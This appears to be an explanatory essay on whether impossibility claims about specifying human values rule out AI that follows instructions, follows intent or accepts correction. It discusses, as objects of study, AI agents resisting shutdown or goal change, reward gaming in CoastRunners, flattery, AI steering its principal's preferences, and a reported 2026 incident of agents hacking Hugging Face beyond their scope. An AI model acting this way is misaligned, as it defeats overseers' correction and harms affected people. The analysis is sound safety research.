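# Do impossibility claims about specifying human values apply to AI that follows intent or accepts correction?

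## The impossibility claims and the kinds of AI they might rule out

Value alignment is the task of building artificial intelligence (AI) that acts according to human values. The task becomes urgent when a system pursues goals on its own, since a capable system will pursue a badly chosen goal as efficiently as a good one. Researchers have proposed many ways to write human values down for a machine or have it learn them from people, but some authors argue that none can fully succeed. Their reasons are that ordinary language is ambiguous, that behavior is an unreliable guide to what people prefer, and that no rule for combining the preferences of people who disagree satisfies even a short list of reasonable conditions. A value-specification impossibility claim is a claim that human values cannot be stated, learned or merged well enough to serve as an AI's goal.

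Much of this literature comes from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and his co-authors. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) borrows a distinction from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky between two uses of the word "impossible". It can mean that there is a mathematical proof of impossibility given certain axioms, or that the speaker can't see any way to do the thing. The claims about human values include both kinds. In their survey *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) define an impossibility theorem as a demonstration that a problem has no solution as the claim describes it. A correct theorem therefore has no bearing on an AI that never has to solve the problem in question.

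### Extracting, merging and encoding values

*Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) divides value alignment into three sub-problems: extracting each person's values, then combining them in a way everyone can accept, and finally producing an intelligent system that implements the combination. The table below sorts the main impossibility claims by the sub-problem each would block.

| Claim | Step | Standing according to Brcic and Yampolskiy |
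|---|---|---|
| Behavior does not determine preferences | Extracting | Proof |
| Natural language always leaves some ambiguity | Extracting; also encoding, if the goal is in words | Proof under strict assumptions |
| Arrow's theorem | Merging | Proof |
| Theorems in population ethics | Merging | Proof |
| Anti-codifiability thesis | Encoding | No proof |
| Goodhart's law | Encoding | No proof |
| Corrupt reward signals defeat learning | Encoding | Proof, without simplifying assumptions |

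Values are hard to extract from behavior because behavior depends on both what a person prefers and how well the person plans, and different combinations of the two produce the same behavior. A man who buys cigarettes every morning may prefer smoking to good health and be acting sensibly on that preference, or he may prefer good health and be bad at acting on it. More purchases would not show which explanation is right, because every purchase fits both. Brcic and Yampolskiy report that even Occam's razor, the policy of choosing the simplest explanation, does not identify the right combination. This result applies to inference from behavior alone. Assumptions about how people plan can distinguish the combinations, although Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, warns that the necessary assumptions about human rationality may be controversial. An AI could also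 learn people's values from what they tell it, but Howe and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility of Unambiguous Communication as a Source of Failure in AI Systems*, argue that communication in natural language can never be completely unambiguous.

Yampolskiy assumes for the sake of argument that extraction will succeed, and identifies merging as the "Hard problem" of value alignment. Merging people's moral preferences is probably impossible, on this view, without sacrificing some people's interests. Yampolskiy's proposal avoids merging by giving each person a separate simulated universe. Theorems in population ethics, which is about how to rank outcomes with different numbers of people, also pose problems for merging.

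Only one of the claims about encoding has a proof. The anti-codifiability thesis is a conjecture in moral philosophy that no written code of morality would agree with our moral intuitions in every circumstance. Goodhart's law is a rule of thumb that a numerical measure used as a stand-in for success tends to stop tracking success once someone optimizes for the measure. Gabriel gives the example of an agent trained to maximize its score in the computer game CoastRunners. The agent drove in circles indefinitely, collecting a high score and never finishing the race. The proof is for the claim about reward signals, and it shows that a learning system whose reward is wrong, whether because a sensor fails or because the designers described the reward badly, cannot in general overcome the fault. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that some simplifying assumptions, together with enough cross-checking of the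 reward, avert the problem.

### Arrow's theorem

The best-known of these results is a theorem about collective choice that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, long before the worry about AI. The statement here follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

In Arrow's framework, each person in a finite group ranks a fixed set of options from best to worst, with ties allowed. A ranking must compare every pair of options and be transitive, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. An aggregation rule takes one ranking from each person and returns a single collective ranking of the same kind. The rule uses no information about how strongly anyone prefers one option to another. Arrow left this out deliberately because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's.

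Majority voting is the obvious candidate for such a rule, but it can fail with only three people. Suppose person 1 ranks the options ABC, person 2 ranks them BCA and person 3 ranks them CAB, and the group votes on each pair. A beats B with the votes of persons 1 and 3, and B beats C with the votes of persons 1 and 2. A should then beat C, but C beats A with the votes of persons 2 and 3. The results form a cycle, so they don't give a ranking. Whichever option the group chooses, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

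Earlier writers had looked for a better voting method by examining methods one at a time. Arrow instead wrote down the conditions that a good rule should meet and asked which rules meet them. Apart from the requirement that the output be a ranking, which Arrow built into the idea of a rule, there are four:

1. Unrestricted preferences. The rule must return a ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings. There are 13 ways to rank three options if ties count, so for three people the rule must cope with 13³ = 2,197 combinations.
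2. Unanimity. If everyone strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking must place x above y.
3. Independence of irrelevant alternatives. The collective order of x and y must depend only on how individuals order x and y. Suppose the three voters above changed their rankings to BAC, CAB and BCA. Person 1 would still prefer A to C, and the other two would still prefer C to A. The rule would have to order A and C exactly as it did before, however far B had moved.
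4. Non-dictatorship. There must be no person *d* such that, whenever *d* strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking places x above y, whatever the others prefer.

Arrow proved that with at least three options and at least two people, no rule meets all four conditions, so any rule that meets the first three is a dictatorship. With only two options, majority voting meets all four.

"Dictator" is a technical term here, and it can apply to someone who leads nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines a committee of three that decides by majority vote. One member, Zelig, has no opinions of his own and always adopts those of whoever sits closest. He is therefore always in the majority, which makes him a dictator in Arrow's sense. The example works only because Zelig's habit limits which combinations of rankings can occur. Under unrestricted preferences, a dictator gets his way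 even when everyone else wants the opposite.

The theorem still allows many ways to combine rankings if one of its conditions is dropped or weakened. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, explain that the condition chosen is usually independence, since weakening it avoids dictators, ruling minorities and individual vetoes. Many voting methods do weaken it, but they can produce different winners. In an example from the same paper, 23 people rank three options: four rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. The Borda count awards two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. A third method, ranked pairs, finds a circle of majorities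 like Condorcet's and discards the narrowest, A's one-vote lead over B, so B wins. A developer could merge these 23 rankings, but the choice of method would decide the outcome, and the rankings alone would not determine which method to choose.

### Four things developers might aim for

How much of this matters for AI depends on what developers are trying to build. Two terms help describe the options. A principal is a person or body whose instructions or intentions an AI serves. An overseer is a person or body with the authority to stop or correct the AI. One person can fill both roles, or they can be held separately. For example, a hospital's AI might have a doctor as its principal and a safety board as its overseer.

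The most demanding aim is ambitious value alignment, which means building an AI that acts independently on a full account of what is good for humanity. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes one version, in which the AI learns an explicit utility function (a formula that scores outcomes by how good they are) from human behavior and then maximizes it. The argument for learning the function from data is that small errors in a handwritten one can lead to bad results. The notice for the University of Cambridge's *Ambitious Value Learning* reading group calls this the "traditional" research agenda in AI safety. Another version is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, quoted by Yampolskiy, in which an AI would carry out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", as far as humanity's wishes converge. Ambitious value alignment has to complete all three of Yampolskiy's steps for everyone.

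Intent alignment requires less. Under its standard definition, an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what you want it to do. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano published this definition in 2018 and repeated it in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. It concerns the system's aim, not its knowledge or skill. An AI that buys apples for its principal in the mistaken belief that the principal likes them better than oranges is still intent-aligned. The "you" in the definition may be one person or a group, and it need not be humanity as a whole.

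Instruction-following is a form of intent alignment in which the AI aims to carry out its principal's instructions as the principal meant them. An assistant with a broader form of intent alignment might book a dental appointment that its principal wants but has never mentioned, but an instruction-following assistant would wait for the request. According to the essay *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, instruction-following is the main target developers are pursuing, and is likely to remain so until the first AI with human-level general abilities.

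The fourth possibility, corrigibility, is an AI's disposition to accept correction, retraining and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people responsible. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four minimum requirements. A corrigible system must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to deceive or manipulate them. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the damage. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it and any new systems it creates. An agent that maximizes a utility function has a strong default incentive to violate these requirements, because it will usually score higher on its current function by keeping it. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent anyone from replacing that function, even when it knows that its programmers meant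 to give it a different one.

Unlike the other three aims, corrigibility does not by itself tell an AI what to do. It concerns what happens when the AI's goal turns out to be wrong, and developers could in principle combine it with any goal. Soares and colleagues' formal model starts from a utility function that is the programmers' first attempt and may contain mistakes. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives three reasons to expect that developers will need to correct an AI. They may have specified the goal badly, as when a system that aims for users' approval flatters them. The AI may have learned the wrong goal from sound training examples, an error that shows only in unfamiliar situations. Or the developers may come to want something else, perhaps because the AI has helped moral philosophers make progress.

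### How much each target leaves to specify

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, of the AI company DeepMind, divides the possible targets for AI alignment more finely, into six: a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, and values. Each requires something different from the people who build the AI.

An AI that obeys instructions literally needs only the words, so it can give people what they asked for but didn't want, as happened when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold. To act on what a person intends, the AI must also understand what people usually leave unsaid. That may take a complete model of human language and knowledge of the surrounding culture and institutions, but nobody has to write out a theory of the good.

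Building an AI to follow preferences requires further assumptions and design choices. If the AI works from revealed preferences, those shown in a person's choices, its developers must assume something about how rational people are, as the example of the smoker illustrates. They also have little evidence of what people prefer in rare situations such as emergencies. Informed preferences are those a person would have with full information and sound reasoning. Using them corrects for ignorance, but someone has to design the correction, and a well-informed person may still want to hurt somebody.

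An AI aligned with people's interests needs an account of what makes a life go well. Gabriel thinks people disagree fairly little about this, since most would include things like health, shelter, education and social relationships. Serving several people still requires a way to trade off their interests. To align an AI with values, developers need moral principles and an answer to who has the right to choose them. Gabriel's discussion of the list focuses mainly on one person with one AI, where there is nobody else's ranking to merge. When an AI must act for several people who disagree, it has to merge their rankings, and Arrow's theorem becomes relevant.

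The order of the list is only a rough guide to difficulty, because a simple instruction can be hard to follow. Gabriel gives the example of a person who tells an AI to do what is best for everyone. To follow that instruction as the person meant it, the AI would need some view of what is good for everyone, so an instruction-following system would face much the same question as an ambitiously aligned one.

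Gabriel also distinguishes between minimalist and maximalist value alignment. The minimalist approach aims to tie AI to some plausible scheme of human value and avoid unsafe outcomes. The maximalist approach, which is close to ambitious value alignment, seeks the correct or best scheme for a whole society or the whole world. Gabriel thinks even the maximalist project can survive moral disagreement. On this account, the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, without first having to discover the one true moral theory.

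The dispute is over which of these kinds of AI the impossibility claims rule out. Yampolskiy holds that they count against every form of human control, including control by direct orders, because orders can be ambiguous, contradictory or malicious. Critics reply that the claims rule out only ambitious value alignment, not AI that serves a particular principal or accepts correction. Defenders of the claims answer that the problem of reconciling human values arises again once principals conflict or gain power through their AI.

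## The case that the claims reach every form of human control

If human values are too hard to specify, developers could try to build an AI that just does what people tell it to do. Yampolskiy calls this idea naive in *On Controllability of AI*. He defines the control problem as how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence, and he gives three reasons why an AI that follows orders precisely would not solve it. Orders can contradict each other or themselves. Human language is ambiguous, so the AI may misread an order. And the AI may fulfil an order literally but in a way nobody wanted, as in the story of King Midas. Yampolskiy allows that some capacity to take in human feedback may be desirable. He says a solution would need an AI that works more like an ideal advisor, which would avoid both misread orders and malevolent ones, but he then argues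 that the ideal advisor fails too.

The argument is about the worst case, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) that repeatedly improves itself. Yampolskiy chose this case because a solution to it would also work for easier ones. But a problem that has no solution in the worst case may have one in an easier case. Yampolskiy says people can fully control a program that only plays tic-tac-toe, and he leaves the cases in between for future work.

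### Four types of control

Yampolskiy distinguishes four types of control, which differ in how much the AI decides for itself. His example is a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!"

| Type of control | What the car does | Closest aim |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops immediately, even in the middle of the highway | None of the four (literal obedience) |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder | Instruction-following |
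| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and pulls over at the first rest stop | Intent alignment in its broader form |
| Delegated | Waits for no command and stops at the gym, on the theory that the passenger could use a workout | Ambitious value alignment |

The last column is only approximate. A passenger who asks a car to stop normally means somewhere safe, so implicit control matches instruction-following better than explicit control does. Under aligned control, the car acts on the purpose it guesses is behind the instruction. This helps if the guess is right, but the car might drive to a rest stop ten miles away when a passenger who feels sick would rather stop on the shoulder. Under delegated control, the car drives to the gym for the good of one passenger, whereas ambitious value alignment aims at the good of humanity. In both cases the AI works from its own account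 of what is good and needs no instructions. Yampolskiy's main example of delegated control is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for humanity as a whole.

The list does not include corrigibility. The four types describe how a car gets from a request to an action, and a designer could add a brake pedal for the passenger to any of them. Yampolskiy discusses correction only briefly, calling for an "undo" button for any decision to put AI in charge and warning that a badly implemented capacity for correction could become a backdoor.

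### The "Disobey!" paradox

Yampolskiy sets out to prove that none of the four types can provide both safety and control with 100% certainty. His proof for explicit control uses the order "Disobey!" The AI can obey this order only by disobeying, so it violates the order whatever it does, and Yampolskiy concludes that it is not under control. He took the idea from the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which uses a similar self-reference to construct a statement that a formal system cannot prove. He distinguishes "Disobey!" from an order like "draw a four-sided triangle", which an AI can't carry out but which doesn't tell it to disobey.

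The paradox does show that no agent can obey every possible order. This is a weak result, and it doesn't depend on the agent's intelligence. A taxi driver can't obey a passenger who shouts "Disobey!" either, but will still stop when told to. The highway example is a better objection to explicit control, because people really give that order and obeying it literally could kill them.

The survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy, which appeared a year later, takes a similarly limited view of the proof. It classes the uncontrollability of AI as proved, though not rigorously, and only "under degenerate conditions", meaning self-referential orders. According to the survey, the proof holds for any sufficiently complex agent that someone tries to control explicitly, including a human. It even holds for an agent that tries to control itself, so by this standard nobody has self-control. Brcic and Yampolskiy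 call this counterintuitive and suggest that researchers need to work out more carefully what explicit control is. They also say that the status of the other three types of control needs more research.

The proof doesn't cover instruction-following or intent alignment. An AI that tries to do what its principal meant can ask what "Disobey!" meant, or it can treat the order as a joke and ignore it. In harder cases, whether asking is enough depends on how much ambiguity a question can remove.

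### Delegated control

Yampolskiy's argument against delegated control is about whose values the AI would serve. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would carry out the wishes of a version of humanity extrapolated far beyond the present one. He argues that people today would not accept a sudden switch to that version's values, so to go ahead, the AI would have to override them or change them until they agreed. The extrapolated humanity might even conclude that having children is wrong, and so bring about its own extinction.

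He also argues more generally against ideal advisors. An advisor that shared our values would not be very useful, he says, so a superintelligent advisor must have superior, and therefore different, values. He concludes that as long as the values differ, people are neither in control nor safe.

This general argument is doubtful, because an advisor can be useful without having different values. A doctor may share the patient's goal of getting well and still be worth consulting because the doctor knows more medicine. The point about control is stronger. An AI that drives to the gym without asking has taken a decision away from its passenger, even if the workout is good for the passenger. Yudkowsky, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, expected a time when the programmers would have set the AI "irrevocably in motion" and would have no further special role. Ambitious value alignment is hard to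 describe as a form of human control after that point. But critics who want AI to follow intent or accept correction can agree, since they are not defending delegated control.

### Trading control against safety

Instruction-following and intent alignment correspond to the two middle types, implicit and aligned control, so the case against them depends on what Yampolskiy shows about those types. He says very little about either, describing them as intermediates between explicit and delegated control that trade control against safety and guarantee neither. He writes, "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both." He also cites Gabriel's list of alignment targets and reads it as showing that every target leads to some unsafe and undesirable outcomes.

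The trade-off does not fit well with Yampolskiy's expectation that an AI's autonomy will rise and human control will fall as the AI becomes more capable, because he treats more autonomy as equivalent to less safety. If that is right, control and safety decline together, and giving up one does not increase the other. People could instead give up capability to keep control. Yampolskiy himself thinks there could be a balance at which people sacrifice some capability, keep some control and allow the system some autonomy. He writes that such a system could still be very beneficial and carry only a limited degree of risk, which most developers of instruction-following AI would be happy with.

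The car example doesn't show a steady trade-off between control and safety either. Brcic and Yampolskiy define control as the ability of one system to influence another so as to reach the states it wants. A passenger who says "stop" usually wants to end up stationary and alive. The implicit car is more likely to achieve this than the explicit one, so on this definition it gives the passenger more control as well as more safety. Control and safety conflict when the passenger really does want to stop in fast traffic, because the car must then either obey and endanger people or overrule the passenger. No design can avoid every conflict of this kind, but most requests to stop a car don't create one.

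The conflict is most serious when the orders are malevolent, and Yampolskiy argues that such orders create a dilemma. Because people are a danger to themselves and others, an AI under human control may do harm on someone's orders. If the AI makes the decisions instead, people are subject to its whims. He concludes that humanity can either keep control or be controlled by an AI, "but neither option provides control and safety". He also argues that an AI that malicious users could not control would leave everyone else without control too.

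The first half of this dilemma requires control to work, because a malicious person can do harm by giving an AI orders only if the AI carries them out. An AI that faithfully helps a murderer is intent-aligned with the murderer. That is a reason not to build it or not to let murderers use it, but it isn't evidence that intent alignment is impossible. The weight of the objection depends on the evidence about misuse and concentrated power.

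Yampolskiy remarks that if a random user can control an AI, "you are not controlling it". This is true if "you" means the public or the developer, but not if it means the user. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the same distinction more generally, treating control as always relative to who has it and at what level. One group can therefore control a situation in which another has lost control. Losing control at a lower, less crucial level also doesn't necessarily mean losing it at a higher one. For example, a passenger might leave the route to the car but still choose the destination.

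An AI could also do something between obeying everyone and obeying no one. A car could follow its passenger's instructions within limits set by an overseer, and refuse to drive into a crowd. But recognizing which instructions are malicious is difficult. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a game-theoretic model by Mattsson and colleagues that supports Yampolskiy on this point. In the model, if an AI can't tell benign users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps the benign user also helps the malicious one. An AI that can sometimes tell the difference, however, doesn't have to treat all its users alike.

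### When one person's intentions are unclear

The discussion so far has assumed that the passenger knows what they want. The essay *The self-unalignment problem* points out that alignment is a relation between two systems, so what it means in practice depends on the person as well as the AI. If one person's wishes are incomplete or hard to determine, intent alignment has a problem even before anyone tries to combine several people's preferences.

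Vinding (2018), in *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, argues that a single person's preferences can't determine what kind of future world that person would prefer. On this view, a precise description of the world, even one restricted to the things that matter morally, would take far more information than a brain can hold, so people can't have precise preferences about all those things, only coarse ones. Vinding adds that the problem is worse for the future, which will bring moral dilemmas nobody has yet thought about, and compares asking what we would want in such cases to asking what our ancestors of ten million years ago wanted to do about space colonization.

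An AI could try to predict what a person would say about a new dilemma if that person knew the relevant facts. Vinding thinks this would be little more than guesswork, because a small amount of new information can reverse a person's view. In Vinding's own example, a modest number of new arguments caused a switch from classical utilitarianism, which weighs happiness against suffering, to negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to reducing suffering. So even near-perfect knowledge of someone's brain today would leave an AI very uncertain about that person's later judgments.

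This is a good argument against telling an AI to create the future its principal would most like and then leaving it alone. It is much weaker against ordinary instructions, because a passenger can want a car to stop without having ranked every possible world. Vinding accepts that people can still give machines rules that reflect their coarse-grained values, and thinks this is the most anyone can expect. Vinding also says that preferences change in response to experience. An AI that takes new instructions as they come suits such preferences better than one that works from a fixed model of its principal.

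The problem is harder to avoid when the principal depends on the AI for information. If a few arguments can reverse someone's ethics, an AI that chooses which arguments to present can influence the instructions it will receive. Großmann calls it a "performative target shift" when an AI's actions change the preferences and values by which people later judge it. Such an AI might follow every instruction and still change what its principal wants by how it presents the options.

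Großmann's main argument about intentions, published in November 2026, is that it is hard to check whether an AI has followed them. Intentions are not directly observable, and the word can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the person would have endorsed. After something goes wrong, it is easy to pick a sense in which the person didn't intend it. Almost any harm then counts as "unintended", which makes the claim that an AI was misaligned very difficult to test.

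Großmann illustrates this with an imaginary AI that invents the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, in 2000. The AI might reasonably count as aligned given what people knew and wanted at the time. But judging it by its consequences would make it misaligned in retrospect if transformers later contributed to severe harm. Großmann proposes fixing the intention or other target in advance, much as courts judge negligence by what people could have known when they acted.

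Instruction-following can meet this demand fairly well, because an instruction and the principal's answers to any questions record what the principal wanted before the AI acted. Broader forms of intent alignment leave less of a record because the AI also acts on wishes that its principal never expressed, as when it books a dental appointment unasked. Christiano's definition of intent alignment does avoid one of the confusions that Großmann describes. It judges an AI by what it is trying to do, so a harmful outcome alone does not show that the AI was misaligned.

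People don't always need hindsight to identify an intention. Großmann discusses the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and quotes one agent from an investigation by the evaluation group METR. The agent wrote that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", but continued because the task was impossible and other agents were doing it. It had identified the limit correctly, so a clearer statement of what the developers wanted would probably not have helped.

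### The demand for certainty

Yampolskiy's recent statements are at least as strong as those in his paper. In an April interview with the talk show Triggernometry (2026), he said that people can't control a superintelligence by giving it orders, and that relying on it as a delegated advisor means losing all control. These are the two extremes of his list of types of control, and he didn't discuss the types in between. He compared looking for a solution to looking for a perpetual motion machine. Because a single mistake could be the last, a "perpetual safety device" would have to make zero mistakes, no matter who built it or how it changed.

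*Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the same argument from a podcast interview. One premise is that guaranteeing permanent safety would be like writing the most complex software ever made with no bugs, then keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. Another is that existential risks allow no second chance, whereas people can recover from ordinary cybersecurity failures. Later in 2026, Yampolskiy discussed superintelligence on *Don't Build Gods*, an episode of the podcast The Great Simplification. The episode notes list odds of more than 99% that AI will cause human extinction, and describe that figure as an impossibility claim rather than a calibrated forecast. If so, he is using the number to express his confidence in the argument, and it isn't separate evidence for it.

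Control that falls short of 100% certainty can carry very different levels of risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of losing control is 1% each year. The chance of keeping control for a century is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the annual risk is 0.01%, that chance is about 99%. Any constant risk makes losing control certain eventually, which may be why permanent control seems hopeless. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of never losing control is about 98%. Yampolskiy has reasons to expect the risk to grow, since he thinks AI systems will keep learning and modifying themselves, but the absence of a guarantee doesn't show that the risk will grow.

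The standard also helps little in choosing between policies. Yampolskiy recommends not building superintelligence and instead using narrow tools for tasks such as protein folding, with a human deciding when to use each one. This may be good advice, but nobody can guarantee that every country and company will follow it forever, so it also fails if a policy has to be certain to work. His academic work is more moderate. The 2022 journal version of *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* says that people cannot *fully* control advanced AI, and the 2020 version says that AI can become safer in proportion to the effort people put in.

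A very high standard still makes sense for mistakes that nobody can undo. Großmann agrees that many applications don't need perfect behavior, but warns that rare failures add up over millions of uses and can spread when systems copy themselves or interact. The harm from a failure therefore depends heavily on whether people can catch and reverse it. If an AI misunderstands an instruction but still accepts correction, people may be able to fix the mistake, so the most dangerous failure would be one that stopped the AI from accepting correction.

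Yampolskiy would reply that people can't rely on correction either, because less intelligent agents can't permanently control more intelligent ones. He argues that anything capable of controlling a superintelligence would have to be at least as intelligent, and would then need a controller of its own, and so on without end. He cites Conant and Ashby's theorem that the simplest optimal regulator of a system must be a model of that system. This seems to be a problem for people who need to regulate something they can't understand, though Brcic and Yampolskiy note that the theorem applies only to optimal control, and that a regulator can be good enough without being optimal.

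Yampolskiy also quotes an objection from the AI researchers Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who point out that an AI's designers choose its goals. They say greater intelligence is no threat if the AI uses it only to help people achieve their own goals. In the Triggernometry interview, Yampolskiy said that developers can't simply write such goals into a system; they train it on data and then study the result, much as biologists would study a new species. If he is right that nobody can train a superintelligence to have the aim its developers chose, then instruction-following, intent alignment and corrigibility all face this problem. But this argument doesn't depend on human values being hard to specify. It would apply even if everyone agreed on one simple goal and could state it perfectly.

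## The case that the claims reach only ambitious value alignment

Critics can accept every proof in this literature and still deny that developers need to do what the proofs rule out. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The impossibility claims are about a complete and final specification of human values that covers everyone.
2. An AI that serves a principal doesn't need such a specification. It needs only an adequate reading of what the principal is asking for now.
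3. If the AI misreads a request, the principal can notice the error and correct it.
4. The claims therefore do not show that such an AI is impossible.

The argument works best against the claims about merging people's preferences, such as Arrow's theorem, which pose no problem when there is only one person. Other claims apply to a single principal too. The smoker's purchases alone don't reveal whether he wants to quit, one sentence can be ambiguous, and a faulty reward signal can spoil the training of an AI meant only to follow instructions. To answer these claims, the critics have to argue that an AI's understanding of what a person wants can be incomplete and still adequate. An AI that doesn't know whether the smoker wants to quit can still buy cigarettes when he asks for them.

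### Trying to help and knowing what is good

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, describes alignment as the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing, and treats figuring out which thing is right as a separate problem. He intends this definition *de dicto*, meaning that the AI is trying to satisfy the description "what the principal wants". An AI that buys apples because it wrongly believes its principal wants them therefore still counts as aligned, even if the principal wants oranges. On a *de re* reading, the AI would have to be trying to buy oranges. An AI can also make moral mistakes, or overlook a side effect that its principal would hate, and still meet Christiano's definition.

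Part of the AI's job is to find out what the principal wants. In the fruit example, Christiano says the AI should decide whether to ask by considering how much the choice matters to the principal, how confident it is in its guess, and how annoying the question would be. It may also get this decision wrong, for instance by not realizing that it could have interrupted the principal to ask.

A definition can't make an AI safe, and an AI that tries hard to help but badly misunderstands what people want could do great harm. But the distinction weakens the impossibility claims, most of which concern what an AI can know about human values. An AI can keep learning about its principal after it is built, so developers don't have to finish describing human values before turning it on. Some of the specification problem remains, though. Christiano concedes that "what H wants", where H is the human operator,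 is an even more problematic phrase than "trying", and that without a clearer account of it nobody will be able to build the AI he describes.

In another essay, *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano describes two extremes of what an AI might learn. A narrow learner infers that its user is trying to schedule an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or to fix a bug without introducing new ones. A maximally ambitious learner has learned its user's preferences about the very long term, well enough to keep pursuing them after the user dies. It would have to learn how the user weighs other people's welfare, which kinds of creatures matter, and what to do about population ethics. Christiano suspects that in many such cases there is no unified notion of "what I want". Vinding similarly doubts that a person has precise preferences about the far future, but Christiano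 sees this problem as a reason to take the narrow approach more seriously.

Christiano is not sure that the narrow approach is enough, because a sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and people will eventually want to use those plans. He answers that people have some clear goals that are useful for almost anything else they might want, such as understanding the world, acquiring resources and staying in effective control of their AI systems. An AI could use all its ingenuity to pursue these goals and leave the ultimate ends to its user. It would need a robust concept of "meaningful control", but he thinks it would not need to resolve questions on which people's intuitions conflict.

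### Instruction-following and its 2025 revision

Seth Herd makes a more practical case in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*. An instruction-following AI has to learn what people tend to mean by what they say, which is easier than learning what would be good for them.

The main attraction of such an AI is that developers can use it to help align itself and its successors. They can instruct it to be honest about its intentions, or to "do what I mean and check", which includes predicting the likely results of a major request before carrying it out. If its answers worry them, they can tell it to stop and then retrain it, so they have less need to get everything right on the first try. A deceptive AI could give reassuring answers, so this help is only as reliable as the AI's existing disposition to follow instructions, a limit Herd accepts.

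In 2025, Herd wrote that instruction-following would be harder than he had previously thought, and that developers were more likely to try it. He still thought it was probably easier than full value alignment. One reason he expected it to be harder was a problem with training an AI to carry out the last instruction it received. If its principal tells it to fetch coffee, a new instruction could prevent it from finishing, so it has a reason to stop the principal from giving one.

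Herd's best proposed fix is to make the AI care most about following the next instruction, whatever that turns out to be. But an AI with this priority has a reason to avoid being shut down, because it can't follow instructions when it is off. Developers could add a ranked list of standing orders: first shut down if told to, then stay open to new instructions, then carry out the latest one. Herd says this feels "uncomfortably like a clumsy hack", though one that developers might well try.

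Another problem is that developers train current systems for several things at once, including refusing harmful requests and solving hard problems. An AI with a long memory could reason about how these goals fit together and remember its conclusions, which would gradually change its behavior. Herd expects an AI trained only to follow instructions would probably settle on that goal, but he finds the result of training on a mixture of goals much harder to predict. His remaining concerns are how an AI identifies its principal and what happens when many people control powerful AIs.

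The coffee problem and the mixture of goals would exist even if human values were easy to specify, so they don't support the impossibility claims, but they show that instruction-following needs its own specification. The ranked list is far shorter than an account of human values, but developers would have to get its order right before the AI was capable enough to resist changes to it.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

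Ram Potham and Max Harms propose avoiding some of these difficulties by making corrigibility an AI's only goal. Everything the AI does would serve to empower its principal to understand, guide and correct it. The agents that worried Soares and colleagues had some other goal, which gave them a reason to resist correction that this AI would lack. It might still fetch coffee, but only as a way of staying under its principal's direction, so it would lose nothing by stopping halfway.

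Supporters also hope that a small error in making an AI correctable would be safe. If the AI were slightly wrong about what correction involves but still wanted its principal to find and fix its faults, it would help fix that error. An AI with slightly wrong values would have no such reason to help.

Herd thinks corrigibility is probably a better target than instruction-following. It avoids the coffee problem and the mixture of goals, but it doesn't settle who the principal is or how many people should control such systems. He doubts that developers would adopt it, because they would have to give up the training goals they already use. The proposal also relies on terms like "empower", and it can be unclear whether an AI that shows its principal only the most persuasive facts is informing or steering them. Whether developers can define such terms without a theory of human values is a separate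 question.

### The cost of agreeing on many values

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a mathematical argument for aiming at fewer values. He posted the analysis in February 2025 as *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* and published a later version in 2026 as *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*.

The model contains *N* agents, some human and some AI, and *M* objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective gives every possible situation a score between 0 and 1. The agents have different information and prior beliefs about the situation, so they expect different scores. They exchange messages and update their beliefs until, for each objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most a small amount ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ. Here ε is the tolerated disagreement and δ is the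 tolerated chance of failure.

Nayebi proves that in the worst case, no method of communication can guarantee agreement with fewer than *M* × *N*² × log(1/ε) bits, up to a constant factor. This holds even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. The table below leaves out the constant and sets ε to 1/1,024, so the base-2 logarithm is 10.

| Objectives | Agents | Bits |
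|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 200 |
| 5 | 100 | 500,000 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000,000 |

Doubling the number of objectives doubles the cost. Doubling the number of agents quadruples it, because every pair has to agree.

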